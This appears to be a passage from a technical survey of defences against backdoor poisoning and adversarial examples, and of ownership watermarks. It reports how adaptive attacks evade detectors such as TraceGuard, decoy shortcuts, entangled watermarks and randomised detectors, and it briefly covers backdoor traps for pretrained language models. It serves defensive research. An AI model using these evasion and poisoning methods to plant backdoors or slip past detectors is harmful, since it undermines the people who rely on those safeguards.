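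*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* suppresses a class's natural features during the search. The paper illustrates the idea with a linear classifier. Suppose there are three features, for dogs, ships and the trigger, and the attacker's target class is "dog". The weights for "dog" are (5, 0, 3) and those for "ship" are (0, 7, 0). The highest score an input of length 1 can reach for a class is the length of that class's weight vector.

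| Class | Highest score | Highest score without the class's own feature |
|---|---|---|
| Dog (backdoored) | 5.8 | 3 |
| Ship | 7 | 0 |

The ordinary search points to "ship". When the search must stay orthogonal to each class's own clean examples, only the trigger is left and "dog" is the clear outlier. In a neural network, the defender uses about ten clean pictures per class to learn which late-layer features matter to that class, then adds a penalty that discourages the search from using those features without forbidding them.

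The designers tested this at the lowest poisoning rates that still produced a working backdoor. They also devised an attack that adds the trigger to images of other classes but keeps their correct labels, much like Qi and colleagues' regularisation samples. The table covers CIFAR-10 trials in which the trigger worked on only one class of image, and gives the share in which the detector found the backdoor and identified the correct target.

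| Backdoor | MMBD | MMBD with orthogonalisation |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 66% | 96% |
| BadNets with correctly labelled samples | 40% | 70% |
| Faint chessboard pattern | 32% | 78% |
| Chessboard with correctly labelled samples | 0% | 66% |
| WaNet, which slightly warps the picture | 0% | 20% |

The false alarm rate on clean networks also fell, from 14% to 4%. Each figure comes from ten networks with five runs on each, so the margins of error are wide. The method helps in every row, but the correctly labelled samples still make a backdoor harder to find, and the warping attack usually goes undetected.

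The designers attacked their own method with a trigger made from the features that the search avoids. The target class was "dog" and the trigger was a dog's face, 16 pixels across. They blended a random 8 × 8 piece of the face into each poisoned picture, so that the poisoned pictures together covered the whole face. They then measured how similar the triggered pictures were to real dogs on the features that matter for "dog".

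| Strength of the blend | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of triggered pictures to dogs | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Similarity of dogs to one another | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Attack success rate | 88.3% | 98.8% | 100% |
| Clean accuracy | 91.2% | 91.5% | 91.5% |
| Backdoor detected | 100% | 100% | 90% |

At the highest strength, triggered pictures were almost as similar to dogs as dogs are to one another. Clean accuracy did not fall and the attack became more reliable, so the only drawback of imitation here was a more visible trigger. Some of the attack's success may not depend on the backdoor, because a dog's face is good evidence for the label "dog".

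The detector still found nine in ten of these backdoors. One likely reason is that the similarity score covers only features that matter for dogs. A patch of a dog's face on a ship also has unnatural edges and an odd position. The network can learn these extra features too, and they are what the search looks for. An attacker could optimise the trigger on a substitute network to leave fewer of them, which would be a harder test than a cropped photograph.

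### Using the pictures to restore separation

When the features of poisoned and clean samples overlap, a defender can look for another difference that separates them. The Local-Feature-Powered Defense (*LFPD*; Guo, Demontis and colleagues, 2024) does this by comparing the images themselves.

The defender finds the ten strongest corners in each picture, where brightness changes sharply in more than one direction, and cuts out a small window around each. Two pictures are similar if many of their windows match. The defender then trains a network with the loss

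$$\sum_i L(f(x_i), y_i) + \beta \sum_{i,j} s_{ij}\,\|\phi(x_i)-\phi(x_j)\|$$

where L is the usual classification loss, φ gives the features and s_ij is the similarity of pictures i and j. Similarity counts only if it exceeds anything found between trusted clean pictures of the same two classes. Otherwise s_ij is zero and the pair has no effect.

Under the new loss, the samples that Adaptive-Blend uses to disguise the attack help expose it. These samples carry the trigger but keep their correct labels, such as a triggered ship labelled "ship". A triggered cat labelled "aeroplane" shares their pattern, so the loss moves it towards them and away from the clean aeroplanes. The defender can then flag samples that lie far from the trusted pictures of their class and train the network to forget them.

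On CIFAR-10, the defence flagged every poisoned sample from Qi and colleagues' two attacks, Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch, and from an older attack, TaCT. It flagged at most 0.3% of clean samples. After the forgetting step, Adaptive-Blend's success rate fell from 84.4% to 4.8% and Adaptive-Patch's from 66.1% to 6.3%. Clean accuracy dropped by no more than 1.4 points. Four of the five rival defences could hardly tell poisoned from clean samples in Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch.

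These results are better than a real defender should expect. Guo and colleagues set each threshold where the gap between the detection rate and the false positive rate was largest, which requires knowing which samples are poisoned. All three attacks also predate this defence, so none was designed to avoid matching corners. Adaptive-Blend already partly avoids them, because two of its poisoned pictures share on average only four of the trigger's 16 pieces. A trigger that warps the picture has no fixed pattern to match.

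### Decoy branches that absorb the backdoor

A defender can also divert the backdoor while the network is learning. In 2023, Tang and colleagues proposed a honeypot for pretrained language models that traps a backdoor in the shallow layers during fine-tuning. It works only during training, unlike the trapdoors that catch adversarial examples at test time.

Pretraining makes backdoored samples easier to separate from clean ones. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* reports that a network pretrained on other photographs placed BadNets samples on CIFAR-10 in a sparse region of their own, while a network trained from random weights mixed them with clean samples. The paper's defence, Trapping and Removing, is meant for both cases. It adds a shallow shortcut from the input to the final classifier, in parallel with the main network, and discards the shortcut after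 training.

The shortcut learns simple, repeated patterns faster than the deep main network. The error signals reaching the two branches were about equal at first. Within six epochs, the signal from BadNets samples was more than 20 times as strong in the shortcut as in the main network, while the signals from clean samples stayed about equal.

During training, the prediction is a weighted average of the two branches. The weight of the main network is

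$$w_o = \frac{E_o}{E_o + E_h}$$

where E_o and E_h are the entropies of the main network's and the shortcut's predictions. Entropy is low when a prediction is confident, so the less certain branch gets more weight. If the shortcut has an entropy of 0.1 on some picture and the main network 0.9, the main network gets 90% of the weight. This lets the main network learn easy clean pictures that the shortcut picked up first, but it would also let the backdoor in. Four further loss terms therefore push the two branches' features and predictions apart and keep the shortcut on its earlier course.

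Across five attacks, the average success rate was 0.48% with all four terms, and between 30% and 89% when the designers removed any one of them. The size of the shortcut also matters.

| Attack success rate after the defence | One block | Two blocks (default) | Three blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| WaNet | 81.71% | 1.33% | 80.41% |
| Dynamic, with a different trigger for each picture | 86.34% | 1.06% | 65.16% |

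WaNet and Dynamic both include images that contain the trigger but have correct labels, which is the main technique Adaptive-Blend uses to disguise its backdoor. The defence therefore works against that technique, but only when the shortcut is the right size. The designers choose the size by a rule based on the main network's architecture and suggest adjusting it for new attacks, which would be hard for a defender who doesn't know whether the data are poisoned. Their main comparison does not include Adaptive-Blend or Adaptive-Patch.

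A low attack success rate also does not mean that the network classifies triggered pictures correctly. In one example, the main network was almost certain that a poisoned picture belonged to a class that was neither the attacker's target nor the correct one. The loss rewards the main network for predicting any label that differs from the shortcut's, even a wrong one.

On a pretrained image network, attacks using two simple triggers succeeded 0.01% and 0.14% of the time against the new design, compared with 8.81% and 10.81% against the 2023 honeypot.

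### How strong was the imitation attack?

The designers of the decoy shortcut also wrote three adaptive attacks on it. The first, described earlier, slows the learning of poisoned samples. The second keeps the shortcut from learning those samples, and the defence cut its success rate from 99.84% to 0.01%. The third imitates benign features, and the defence cut its success rate from 80.84% to 1.90%.

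Without the defence, the imitation attack produced a network with a clean accuracy of 75.58%, while the same architecture reached 91.19% on unpoisoned data in the main experiments. A victim would probably reject a network with such low accuracy. The defended network had a clean accuracy of 90.03%.

But those two networks differ in more than the defence. The attacker trains a substitute network for only 10 epochs while optimising a separate small perturbation for each poisoned picture, whereas the defender trains a new network for 200 epochs. Short training may explain much of the low accuracy, so the 15-point gap is not a reliable measure of how much imitation lowers accuracy. The drop from 80.84% to 1.90% also combines the effect of the decoy with the effect of moving to a new network whose training does not include the attacker's loss.

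The designers attribute the result to the second effect. If they are right, an undefended network trained normally on the same poisoned data might not have learned much of a backdoor either. That would have been the natural control to run, but they do not report it. There is some evidence that the decoy had an effect, because the shortcut still absorbed the poisoned samples first in the attack aimed at it.

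The choice of what to imitate may have weakened the attack further. For a poisoned picture x with perturbation δ, the attacker maximises

$$\cos\big(S(x+\delta),\, S(x)\big)$$

where S gives the features. This keeps a poisoned cat similar to the same cat without the trigger, while the classification loss asks the network to call it an aeroplane. The two goals conflict directly. Zhong and colleagues' attack pulls triggered pictures towards clean pictures of the target class, which agrees with the label the attacker wants. An attack of that kind, carried over to a normally trained network and shown to work there, would be a much stronger opponent for the decoy.

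### When adaptation breaks the attack

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) designed adaptive attacks on *TraceGuard*, their own filter for captioned pictures. Over three training runs, they measured each attack's success with the filter and, as a control, without it. Their evidence comes from models that learn from images and text together, not from ordinary image classifiers.

TraceGuard is a filter based on the argument that a few poisoned examples can affect a large model only if they pull training in the same direction. To do that, they must share something, which may leave traces that a filter can look for. TraceGuard uses pretrained image and text encoders to compute six scores. One measures whether a picture's caption resembles the captions of the ten most similar pictures, and another finds phrases that recur across the dataset. The filter ranks all examples on these scores in several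 ways, looks for examples near the top of several rankings, and uses the agreement between rankings to decide how many to remove.

Across 19 attack settings, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. In 13 of those settings, the attack then succeeded at most 1% of the time. But one attack was as successful as before, even though TraceGuard removed 91% of its poisoned examples.

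In the adaptive tests, the attacker knew how the filter worked. The attacker altered each colour value in the images by up to 8/255 so that similar pictures had more similar captions. For the text, the attacker spread two, four or eight alternative wordings across the poisoned examples.

| Attack and adaptation | Success without filter | Poison removed | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP++, original | 87.4% | 100% | 4.2% |
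| BadCLIP++, images | 8.8% | 99.7% | 9.4% |
| BadCLIP++, images and four wordings | 8.1% | 1.0% | 10.2% |
| MP-Nav, original | 94.3% | 100% | 0.7% |
| MP-Nav, images | 3.9% | 75.0% | 0.8% |
| MP-Nav, two wordings | 95.4% | 100% | 0.7% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor, original | 26.5% | 100% | 1.6% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor, two wordings | 33.9% | 12.7% | 16.5% |

The third row seems to show the trade-off that Li and colleagues predict, since the attacker hid 99% of the poison but the attack then rarely worked. The second row suggests another explanation. Changing only the images weakened BadCLIP++ just as much, even though the filter still found nearly all the poison. The perturbations may have spoiled the attack's visual trigger, in which case a more careful attacker might hide the poison without losing the backdoor. Li and colleagues also say the result doesn't show that every successful adaptation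 must weaken the attack.

The Text-Guided Backdoor is a noisy counterexample. Using two wordings hid most of its poison, probably because repeated text had been the clearest sign of this attack. The average success rate without the filter did not fall, but it had a standard deviation of 19 points between runs, and the original attack was already fairly weak. With eight wordings, the average fell to 11.5%, so there may be a limit to how far an attacker can spread the pattern.

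Attacks may also escape this filter without being adapted to it. TraceGuard's detection of the original BadCLIP++ fell from 100% to 1% with a different pretrained encoder. Li and colleagues also resampled the same attack's data to vary the share of poisoned examples. At each of the four lowest shares, all below 5%, the filter removed 10% of the examples, but none of the removed examples were poisoned.

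## Entangling features so that they cannot be isolated

Attacks on trapdoors, attractors and dummy classes all depend on treating what the defender added as separate from the ordinary classifier. A defender could train the network so that the two overlap, in the hope that removing one will damage the other. The attractor defence uses a version of this, merging two networks through shared layers, and attackers do something similar when they hide poisoned samples among clean ones.

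The most thorough work on entanglement as a defence concerns ownership watermarks, which help the owner of a network prove that somebody copied it. These watermarks do not detect attacks and are unrelated to the image watermarks that serve as attractors. But the owner faces a simpler form of the same problem, which is to add an unusual behaviour that nobody can separate from the ordinary ones.

### How copying removes a watermark

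To watermark a network, the owner trains it to give a wrong label to some secret inputs. For example, the network might label a handwritten 1 as a 9 whenever the image has a small white square in the corner. Like a trapdoor, this is a backdoor that the owner plants. If a competitor's network makes the same strange mistake, it is probably a copy.

In model extraction, a thief sends ordinary inputs to the owner's network, records the answers and trains a new network on them. Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, show with a small example why the watermark tends to disappear. The inputs are two numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label is 1 if their sum exceeds 1. The owner also wants the label 1 whenever x₂ = −1, which never happens in ordinary data. With R(x) for the larger of x and 0, this network does both, giving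 the label 1 when its score is positive:

$$s = R(x_1) + 2R(x_2) - R(x_2+2) + 1$$

For ordinary inputs the score simplifies to x₁ + x₂ − 1, which is correct. When x₂ = −1 the score equals x₁, so the watermark works too. A thief who trains a copy on ordinary inputs gets a score of roughly 0.96R(x₁) + 1.08R(x₂) − 1. When x₂ = −1, the copy's score is at most −0.04, so the copy does not carry the watermark.

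Both tasks use the third term of the owner's network, but sharing that neuron did not save the watermark. The marked network answers ordinary inputs exactly as an unmarked one would, so those answers contain no trace of the watermark for the thief to copy. Entanglement therefore works only if the watermark affects the answers to ordinary inputs, or if the thief's training happens to produce the same shared features.

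A trained network may use separate neurons for ordinary and watermarked inputs. When Jia and colleagues watermarked a digit classifier with a single hidden layer of 32 neurons, the watermarked digits activated different neurons than ordinary digits did, and fewer of them.

### The soft nearest neighbour loss

To make the two tasks share features, the owner needs a measure of overlap that training can increase. Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, developed an earlier measure for this purpose. Suppose that each point picks another point at random, with nearer points more likely. The loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that a point picks a member of its own group:

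$$\ell = -\frac1b\sum_{i=1}^{b}\log\frac{\sum_{j\neq i,\;y_j=y_i} e^{-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/T}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-\|x_i-x_k\|^2/T}}$$

Here b is the number of points and y gives each point's group. The temperature T sets the scale, and at low temperatures only the closest neighbours matter.

For four points on a line with T = 1 and groups {0, 1} and {4, 5}, each point's probability of selecting a neighbour from its own group is above 99.9%, and the loss is about 0.0002. If the groups are {0, 2} and {1, 3} instead, the point at 0 has a neighbour from its own group at distance 2, with weight e⁻⁴ = 0.018, and neighbours from the other group at distances 1 and 3, with weights 0.368 and 0.0001. Its probability of selecting its own group is 0.018/0.386, or 4.7%, which contributes 3.05 to the sum. The point at 2 has neighbours from the other group at distance 1 on both sides, so its probability is only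 2.4% and its contribution is 3.72. By symmetry, the points at 3 and 1 contribute the same two amounts, and the average is about 3.4.

A higher value therefore means more entanglement. Two large, equal groups mixed at random would score about 0.69, since the neighbour picked for each point would come from that point's own group half the time. The second example scores much higher because every point's nearest neighbours belong to the other group.

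Jia and colleagues apply the measure to two groups, the watermark inputs and ordinary inputs from the class whose label the watermark produces. In the example above, these would be marked 1s and ordinary 9s. The training loss is

$$L = L_{CE} - \kappa\sum_{l}\ell^{(l)}$$

where L_CE is the usual cross-entropy, ℓ⁽ˡ⁾ is the soft nearest neighbour loss at layer l and κ sets its weight. Because of the minus sign, training raises the entanglement. The owner alternates several batches of ordinary data, with κ = 0, with one batch that contains both groups. The network learns to represent a marked 1 much as it represents a 9, instead of simply adding a separate rule for white squares.

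### How much of the watermark survives

Jia and colleagues compared their method with an ordinary watermark. In the comparison, the thief knew the network's architecture and queried the network with the inputs it was trained on. The success rate is the share of watermark inputs that get the owner's chosen label, minus the share that get it from an unmarked network.

| Task | Accuracy lost by entangling | Entangled, before copying | Entangled, after copying | Ordinary watermark, after copying |
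|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.1 points | 99.9% | 65.7% | 0.3% |
| Clothing pictures (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.2 points | 87.8% | 58.1% | 9.0% |
| Spoken words | 0.6 points | 96.5% | 41.7% | 3.6% |
| Clothing pictures, with a ResNet | 3.3 points | 94.2% | 24.6% | 5.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.4 points | 25.7% | 18.7% | 7.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.3 points | 67.9% | 21.6% | 8.3% |

Even a low success rate can be useful, because the owner can query a suspect network many times. At a success rate of 18.7%, just under 100 queries are enough to claim ownership with 95% confidence.

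The evidence is weakest for CIFAR-10. The entangled watermark worked only about a quarter of the time even before copying, and the two success rates after copying had standard deviations of 12 and 14 points. ResNets are generally harder to entangle. Jia and colleagues attribute this to skip connections, which add a block's input directly to its output and so carry the visible difference between a marked picture and an ordinary one through to later layers.

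### The designers' own attacks

Standard methods for removing backdoors worked poorly against the entangled watermark. Pruning little-used neurons brought the watermark's success rate below 20% only after reducing the copy's accuracy by more than 40 percentage points. Entanglement is meant to have this effect, because the neurons that carry the watermark also process ordinary pictures.

A thief who knew the trigger and all the settings could remove the watermark completely, so Jia and colleagues treat these as a secret key. They then tested a thief who knew everything except which pair of classes the watermark used. The thief guessed a pair and trained the copy with the sign of κ reversed, to separate the two groups. On clothing pictures, a correct guess cut the watermark's success rate from 48.8% to 6.3%, and a wrong guess cut it to 22.8%. On digits, a correct guess cut the rate from 41.6%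 to 0.1%, and a wrong guess cut it to 30.1%.

With ten classes there are 90 possible pairs, and Jia and colleagues argue that training a copy for each would defeat the purpose of stealing the network. But a thief who already knew the trigger could probably find the pair with much less computation, by adding the trigger to a few pictures of each class and seeing which labels changed.

Two other attacks had little effect. Fine-tuning a stolen traffic-sign classifier on a second set of signs left the watermark in place unless the learning rate was high enough to destroy what the network had learned. When a thief added a second watermark to obscure who owned the model, the owner could remove the second watermark by pruning the copy and retraining it on the original network's outputs, and the original watermark survived.

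A thief can also leave the watermark in place but refuse to answer the owner's test queries. Jia and colleagues ran two standard outlier detectors on the last hidden layer of a clothing classifier and gave random answers to anything flagged. One detector caught 99.9% of watermark inputs and lowered accuracy by 7.0 points, and the other caught 92.8% and lowered it by 8.6. The researchers count this as a success for the watermark, because the thief's product gets worse. A detector that lowers accuracy by 7 points must have flagged at least 7% of ordinary inputs. But it also caught nearly every watermark input, which shows that the two groups were still largely distinct in that layer, despite a training loss designed to mix them.

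### Independent tests

*SoK* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) tested eleven watermarks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet against a large set of removal attacks. An attack succeeded if it removed the watermark and lowered the copy's accuracy by no more than five points. No watermark withstood every attack. The entangled one was among the hardest to remove, and on ImageNet it was the only one to survive all the attacks that alter a stolen network's parameters.

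The results for copying varied with the thief's starting point:

| How the thief trains the copy | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch, same architecture | Survives | Survives |
| From scratch, different architecture | Removed | Survives |
| From a network already trained on another task | Removed | Removed |

The last method, transfer learning, took 23 hours on ImageNet with a single graphics processor and cost about $10. Lukas and colleagues suggest that the entangled watermark is stored in low-level features, which a pretrained network already has and does not relearn. If so, the watermark survives copying only when the thief's network develops features similar to the owner's.

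*MEA-Defender* (Lv, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar weakness on CIFAR-10. The entangled watermark's success rate was 18.74% when the copy had the same architecture as the original and 3.37% when it had a different one. The higher figure matches Jia and colleagues' result to two decimal places, so it is probably not a new measurement.

Average accuracy can also hide some of the damage to a model. Lukas and colleagues noticed that embedding this watermark sometimes makes a network unlearn a whole class. Because ImageNet has a thousand classes, losing one lowers overall accuracy by only about 0.1 percentage points.

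### The Class-Feature Watermark

A thief who has copied a model can then alter the copy. *Class-feature Watermark* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested this combination of copying and altering, and found a weakness that entanglement does not address. In the older designs, a watermark input is an ordinary picture with a mark added and a different label. No matter how similar the network's features for marked 1s and ordinary 9s become, a decision boundary must still separate a marked 1 from the same 1 without the mark. The paper's removal attack fine-tunes the network to disturb these boundaries, and the attacker does not need to know what the mark is.

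On CIFAR-10, the attack cut the entangled watermark's success rate from 99.9% to 8.8%, while accuracy fell only from 92.0% to 91.4%. An unmarked network gave the owner's label 17.5% of the time, so no evidence of ownership remained. Xiao and colleagues say that eight earlier removal methods fail against entangled watermarks, but in their own results three of the eight cut the success rate to between 12.7% and 23.6%, close to the rate for an unmarked network.

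Xiao and colleagues also found that copying hardly affected the entangled watermark, which still worked more than 99% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 18.7% in Jia and colleagues' tests. The two teams used different watermark sets and extraction attacks, and Xiao and colleagues do not explain the gap. The gap suggests that whether the watermark survives depends heavily on how the owner trains it and how the thief copies the model.

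The Class-Feature Watermark avoids the vulnerable boundary by using unaltered pictures, so no picture has both a marked and an unmarked version. For CIFAR-10, the owner takes 150 pictures from ten unrelated CIFAR-100 classes and trains the network to give them all the same label.

Xiao and colleagues still want these pictures to share features with ordinary ones, but they give two reasons for dropping the soft nearest neighbour loss. The older method also uses that loss to design the trigger, and the new watermark has none. The loss also adjusts its temperature while the network trains, which makes it hard to balance entanglement against accuracy. They replace it with representation similarity, the cosine between the average features of watermark pictures and those of ordinary pictures, added up over the later layers:

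$$L_{\text{RepS}} = \sum_{l}\left|\cos\big(\bar h_l(X_w),\ \bar h_l(X)\big)\right|$$

Training increases this sum. The motivation comes from linear models. A linear layer trained only on inputs along (1, 0) learns nothing about inputs along (0, 1), so an attacker who steals a model using queries orthogonal to the watermark cannot copy the watermark.

Another loss term keeps the watermark pictures close together, especially in the directions where copying tends to distort the features. The table compares versions of the watermark on CIFAR-10. The last column shows the share of watermark pictures that still get the owner's label after copying.

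| Training | Accuracy before copying | Similarity score | Success after copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither extra term | 93.7% | 0.19 | 57.3% |
| Soft nearest neighbour loss | 90.1% | 0.85 | 73.3% |
| Representation similarity | 93.3% | 0.92 | 92.0% |
| Similarity and clustering (full method) | 93.3% | 0.75 | 91.3% |

The similarity score is the lowest cosine at any layer, so it favours the method that optimises cosines. The other two columns are a fairer test, and representation similarity does better on both.

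The two metrics also measure different things. Suppose a network represents each picture by two features, with two ordinary pictures at (4, 3), two at (4, −3) and two watermark pictures at (4, 0). Both groups have the average (4, 0), so the representation similarity is 1, its maximum. But at temperature 1 the soft nearest neighbour loss is about 0.0003, so the groups are almost completely separate. A network can therefore score highly on the newer metric while keeping the watermark pictures in a tight cluster of their own, and the clustering term encourages such a cluster.

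After removal attacks, watermark pictures tend to move together to a second label, so Xiao and colleagues have the owner measure the share that get either the original label or this second one. On CIFAR-10 copies, the new watermark's share was 88% to 94% before their removal attack and 75% to 79% after it, compared with 12% for an unmarked network. The entangled watermark scored 22% on the same measure after copying and removal. The paper's abstract gives 70.15% as the new watermark's lowest result across all tasks, but its results table includes a result of 64.67%. When only the original label is counted, the new watermark scored between 56% and 73% on copies after removal.

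These results favour the new design, but the main removal attack exploits the boundary that the design eliminates. Nine other removal methods also left at least 72% on CIFAR-10 copies, though none targets the new watermark's structure.

The test of whether a thief could spot the owner's queries has a similar limitation. The same two kinds of outlier detector that Jia and colleagues used reached an AUC of at most 0.66. But outlier detectors flag isolated points, and the owner's query images form a dense group. A thief who searched a batch of queries for an unusually tight cluster might do better.

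### Shared neurons and distinguishable inputs

"Inseparable" can mean that removing one behaviour from the network damages another, or that nobody can tell from the features which kind of input the network is processing. An ownership watermark benefits from both. A defence that detects attacks needs the behaviours to be hard to remove but the inputs to be easy to distinguish. Jia and colleagues' results suggest that this combination is possible, since pruning could not remove their watermark without much damage to the network's other behaviour, and an outlier detector still caught nearly all the marked inputs.

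If the features do overlap, the cost to a detector is easy to state. Let V be the total variation distance between the features of hostile and ordinary inputs. For any detector that reads only those features,

$$\text{detection rate} - \text{false positive rate} \le V$$

Catching 95% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate requires V to be at least 0.9. If entanglement reduced V to 0.3, no detector could catch more than 35% at that false positive rate. A detector could instead use another layer where the inputs remain distinct, but an attacker with white-box access could then include that layer in the attack.

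The orthogonal attack on trapdoors fails when the direction towards a wrong label is also the direction towards the trapdoor. Entangling the trapdoor for "dog" with ordinary dog features would bring those directions closer, but it would also make real dogs look more like attacks. Suppose that dog features point in one direction and the trapdoor's signature lies at an angle θ to it. A real dog and a cat disguised using only dog features both have a cosine similarity of cos θ with the signature, which is 0 at 90 degrees and 0.5 at 60 degrees. More overlap raises both scores equally, so it does not help a detector tell the two apart. The disguised cat may keep some cat features that give it away, but those do not come from the trapdoor.

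The benefit of entangling features is even less clear for dummy classes. In DUCAT, the real and dummy classes already share every hidden layer, and the two-hot labels make them overlap at the output too. The attack that broke DUCAT did not need to separate them because it lowered the scores of the real class and its dummy class together.

Entanglement is more relevant to attackers who try to extract the ordinary classifier and attack that instead. It could make the merged attractor model harder to take apart, for example by making it harder to train a clean final layer on the shared features. It is less necessary for trapdoors, since networks trained on a trapdoored model's outputs inherited the trapdoors without any entangling loss. In either case, Lukas and colleagues' transfer-learning results suggest that an attacker who starts from another pretrained network may acquire the useful behaviour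 without the features that the defender entangled with it.

Entanglement might also make a network easier to attack. *Reliable Model Watermarking* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that watermarks based on deliberate errors, including the entangled watermark, resist removal largely by distorting the decision boundaries around ordinary data. This creates shortcuts to wrong labels, which an attacker can find by ordinary optimisation without knowing the trigger. The paper proposes instead training the network to classify unusually difficult synthetic pictures correctly, and using that rare ability as the owner's evidence. This remedy would not work for a trapdoor, which needs the shortcut as bait. If the trapdoor's features then overlapped with ordinary ones, the defender would have added an easy route to a wrong label and made its use harder to detect.

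### Few direct tests

Few experiments vary entanglement in a defence against adversarial examples. The closest is by Frosst and colleagues, who used the soft nearest neighbour loss to entangle the ordinary classes with one another in the hidden layers, leaving the final layer to separate them. This slightly improved accuracy, with the CIFAR-10 average over 100 runs rising from 89.71% to 89.90%.

Entangling features also helped with unfamiliar inputs. To judge whether a prediction is trustworthy, the defender finds a picture's nearest neighbours in the training data at each hidden layer and counts how many belong to the predicted class. Frosst and colleagues report that inputs from outside the training distribution, including adversarial examples, have fewer neighbours in the predicted class than normal inputs do, and that entangled networks gave better estimates of uncertainty. They suggest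 that a network that forces each class into a tight cluster may behave inconsistently on an input that fits none of the clusters, whereas an entangled network represents it more coherently.

This is evidence that entanglement and detection can be compatible, but the overlap here is between real classes. The features of cats and dogs mix in the hidden layers, and adversarial inputs remain distinguishable from both. Entangling a trapdoor or dummy class with its real class would mix the two groups that the defender has to tell apart.

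No published experiment appears to have tested this. A suitable one would train the same trapdoored network with several values of κ, attack each version with the orthogonal method, and compare detection rates at a fixed false positive rate. It would also need to measure robust accuracy without the detector, to show whether the entangling loss had made wrong labels easier to reach.

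## What the attacker may know and how defences should be tested

The same defence can catch nearly every attack in one test and almost none in another, depending on what the attacker knows. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three levels of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker computes adversarial examples for the undefended classifier, unaware of the detector. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of defence and how the defender trained it, but has neither the detector's parameters nor the exact training data. A perfect-knowledge attacker has white-box access to everything.

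"Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected" (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors against attackers with different levels of knowledge. Six were much less effective than their designers believed even against zero-knowledge attackers, who did not know a detector was in use and only had to use a stronger attack. One detector, a network that reads the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of the images made by two simple attacks, but only 81% of those made by a stronger attack, while also flagging 28% of clean images. Attackers with perfect knowledge of the detectors got past all ten.

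To simulate an attacker with limited knowledge, Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half, trained a copy of the defence on each half, attacked one copy and tested the resulting inputs on the other. On handwritten digits, 84% of the attacks on the inner-layer detector also worked on the other copy, and 98% did when the changes to the images were 28% larger. Hiding that detector's parameters would therefore have protected it very little.

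### Secret designs and secret keys

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the whole system, as long as the key remains secret. A key is a short piece of information that its owner can change at once, while a leaked design is slow and expensive to replace. By this standard, a defender must allow for an attacker who knows the method, but may assume that the key is secret.

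Many secrets in defences that separate feature regions make poor keys. A trapdoor or a merged watermark decoder is built into the network's weights, so replacing it means retraining. DUCAT's hidden mapping is easy to shuffle, but anyone with the network can work it out again from a few clean images. The random choice of neurons in the amended trapdoor detector is closer to a real key, because the defender can redraw it for every input.

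It is fair to assume that a region boundary is secret if the model runs on the defender's own servers, its visible outputs don't reveal the boundary, and the defender can move the boundary after a leak. The assumption is much weaker for a model that ships inside a phone or a car.

The attacker must also be unable to rebuild the secret from other data. One of the ten detectors measured how close a picture's features were to those of the training pictures. Carlini and Wagner gave the defender 95% of the training digits and the attacker the other 5%. The attacker built a substitute detector from that 5%, and the attack worked as well as before, without larger changes to the pictures. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports a similar result for detectors that recognise AI-generated pictures by how accurately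 an autoencoder can reconstruct them. The attacks worked whether or not the defender used the same autoencoder as the attacker.

Even a good key protects a detector less than it protects a cipher. Decrypting a message with one wrong bit in the key normally gives nonsense, so a codebreaker has to find the exact key. But changing a few bits of a detector's key may hardly change its score, and the attacker only needs a picture that passes under most keys.

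Another of the ten detectors switched off neurons at random, repeated this several times, and flagged a picture if the predictions varied too much. An attacker cannot know in advance which neurons will be switched off, so the random choice acts like a secret key that changes with every picture. Carlini and Wagner optimised each picture against many random choices at once and succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the changes had to be about five times as large as without the detector, but they were still invisible. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only one of the ten defences that they had not completely broken.

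### A detector with a secret bit vector

*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) uses a key with one secret bit for each colour value. The detector multiplies each value, on the 0–1 scale, by 10^k and moves the result to a neighbouring prime, down if the secret bit is 0 and up if it is 1. With k = 2, a value of 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, so the new value is 0.37 or 0.41.

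The detector then finds the picture's nearest neighbours twice, once by the network's features and once among the prime-rounded pictures, and measures how much the two sets of neighbours differ. An attack is expected to change the features a lot but the rounded picture only slightly. The paper's main theorem guarantees a nonzero gap between clean and attacked pictures only if certain bounds don't overlap.

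Against attacks that ignored the defence, the detector was more than 95% accurate in 12 of 13 cases. Kaul and colleagues then tested an attacker who knows everything except the secret bits, and who draws many random keys to look for a picture that does well on average across them. Against this attacker, they report 84% to 90% detection on three datasets. If "detection" here means accuracy, as in their other tests, it also counts clean pictures that were correctly passed. If half the pictures were clean and the detector passed 98% of those, 84% accuracy would mean that it caught only 70% of attacks.

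Both of the paper's adaptive attacks assume that the key is secret. A leak might make little difference, because the key hardly affects the picture. With k = 4, a pixel value of 0.38 becomes 3,800, and the neighbouring primes are 3,797 and 3,803. The secret bit determines whether the value becomes 0.3797 or 0.3803, a difference of about one-fiftieth of the usual perturbation limit. The paper's bound for k = 4 implies that the two choices always differ by less than one step on the 0–255 scale. With k = 8, they typically differ by about 0.0000002 on the 0–1 scale.

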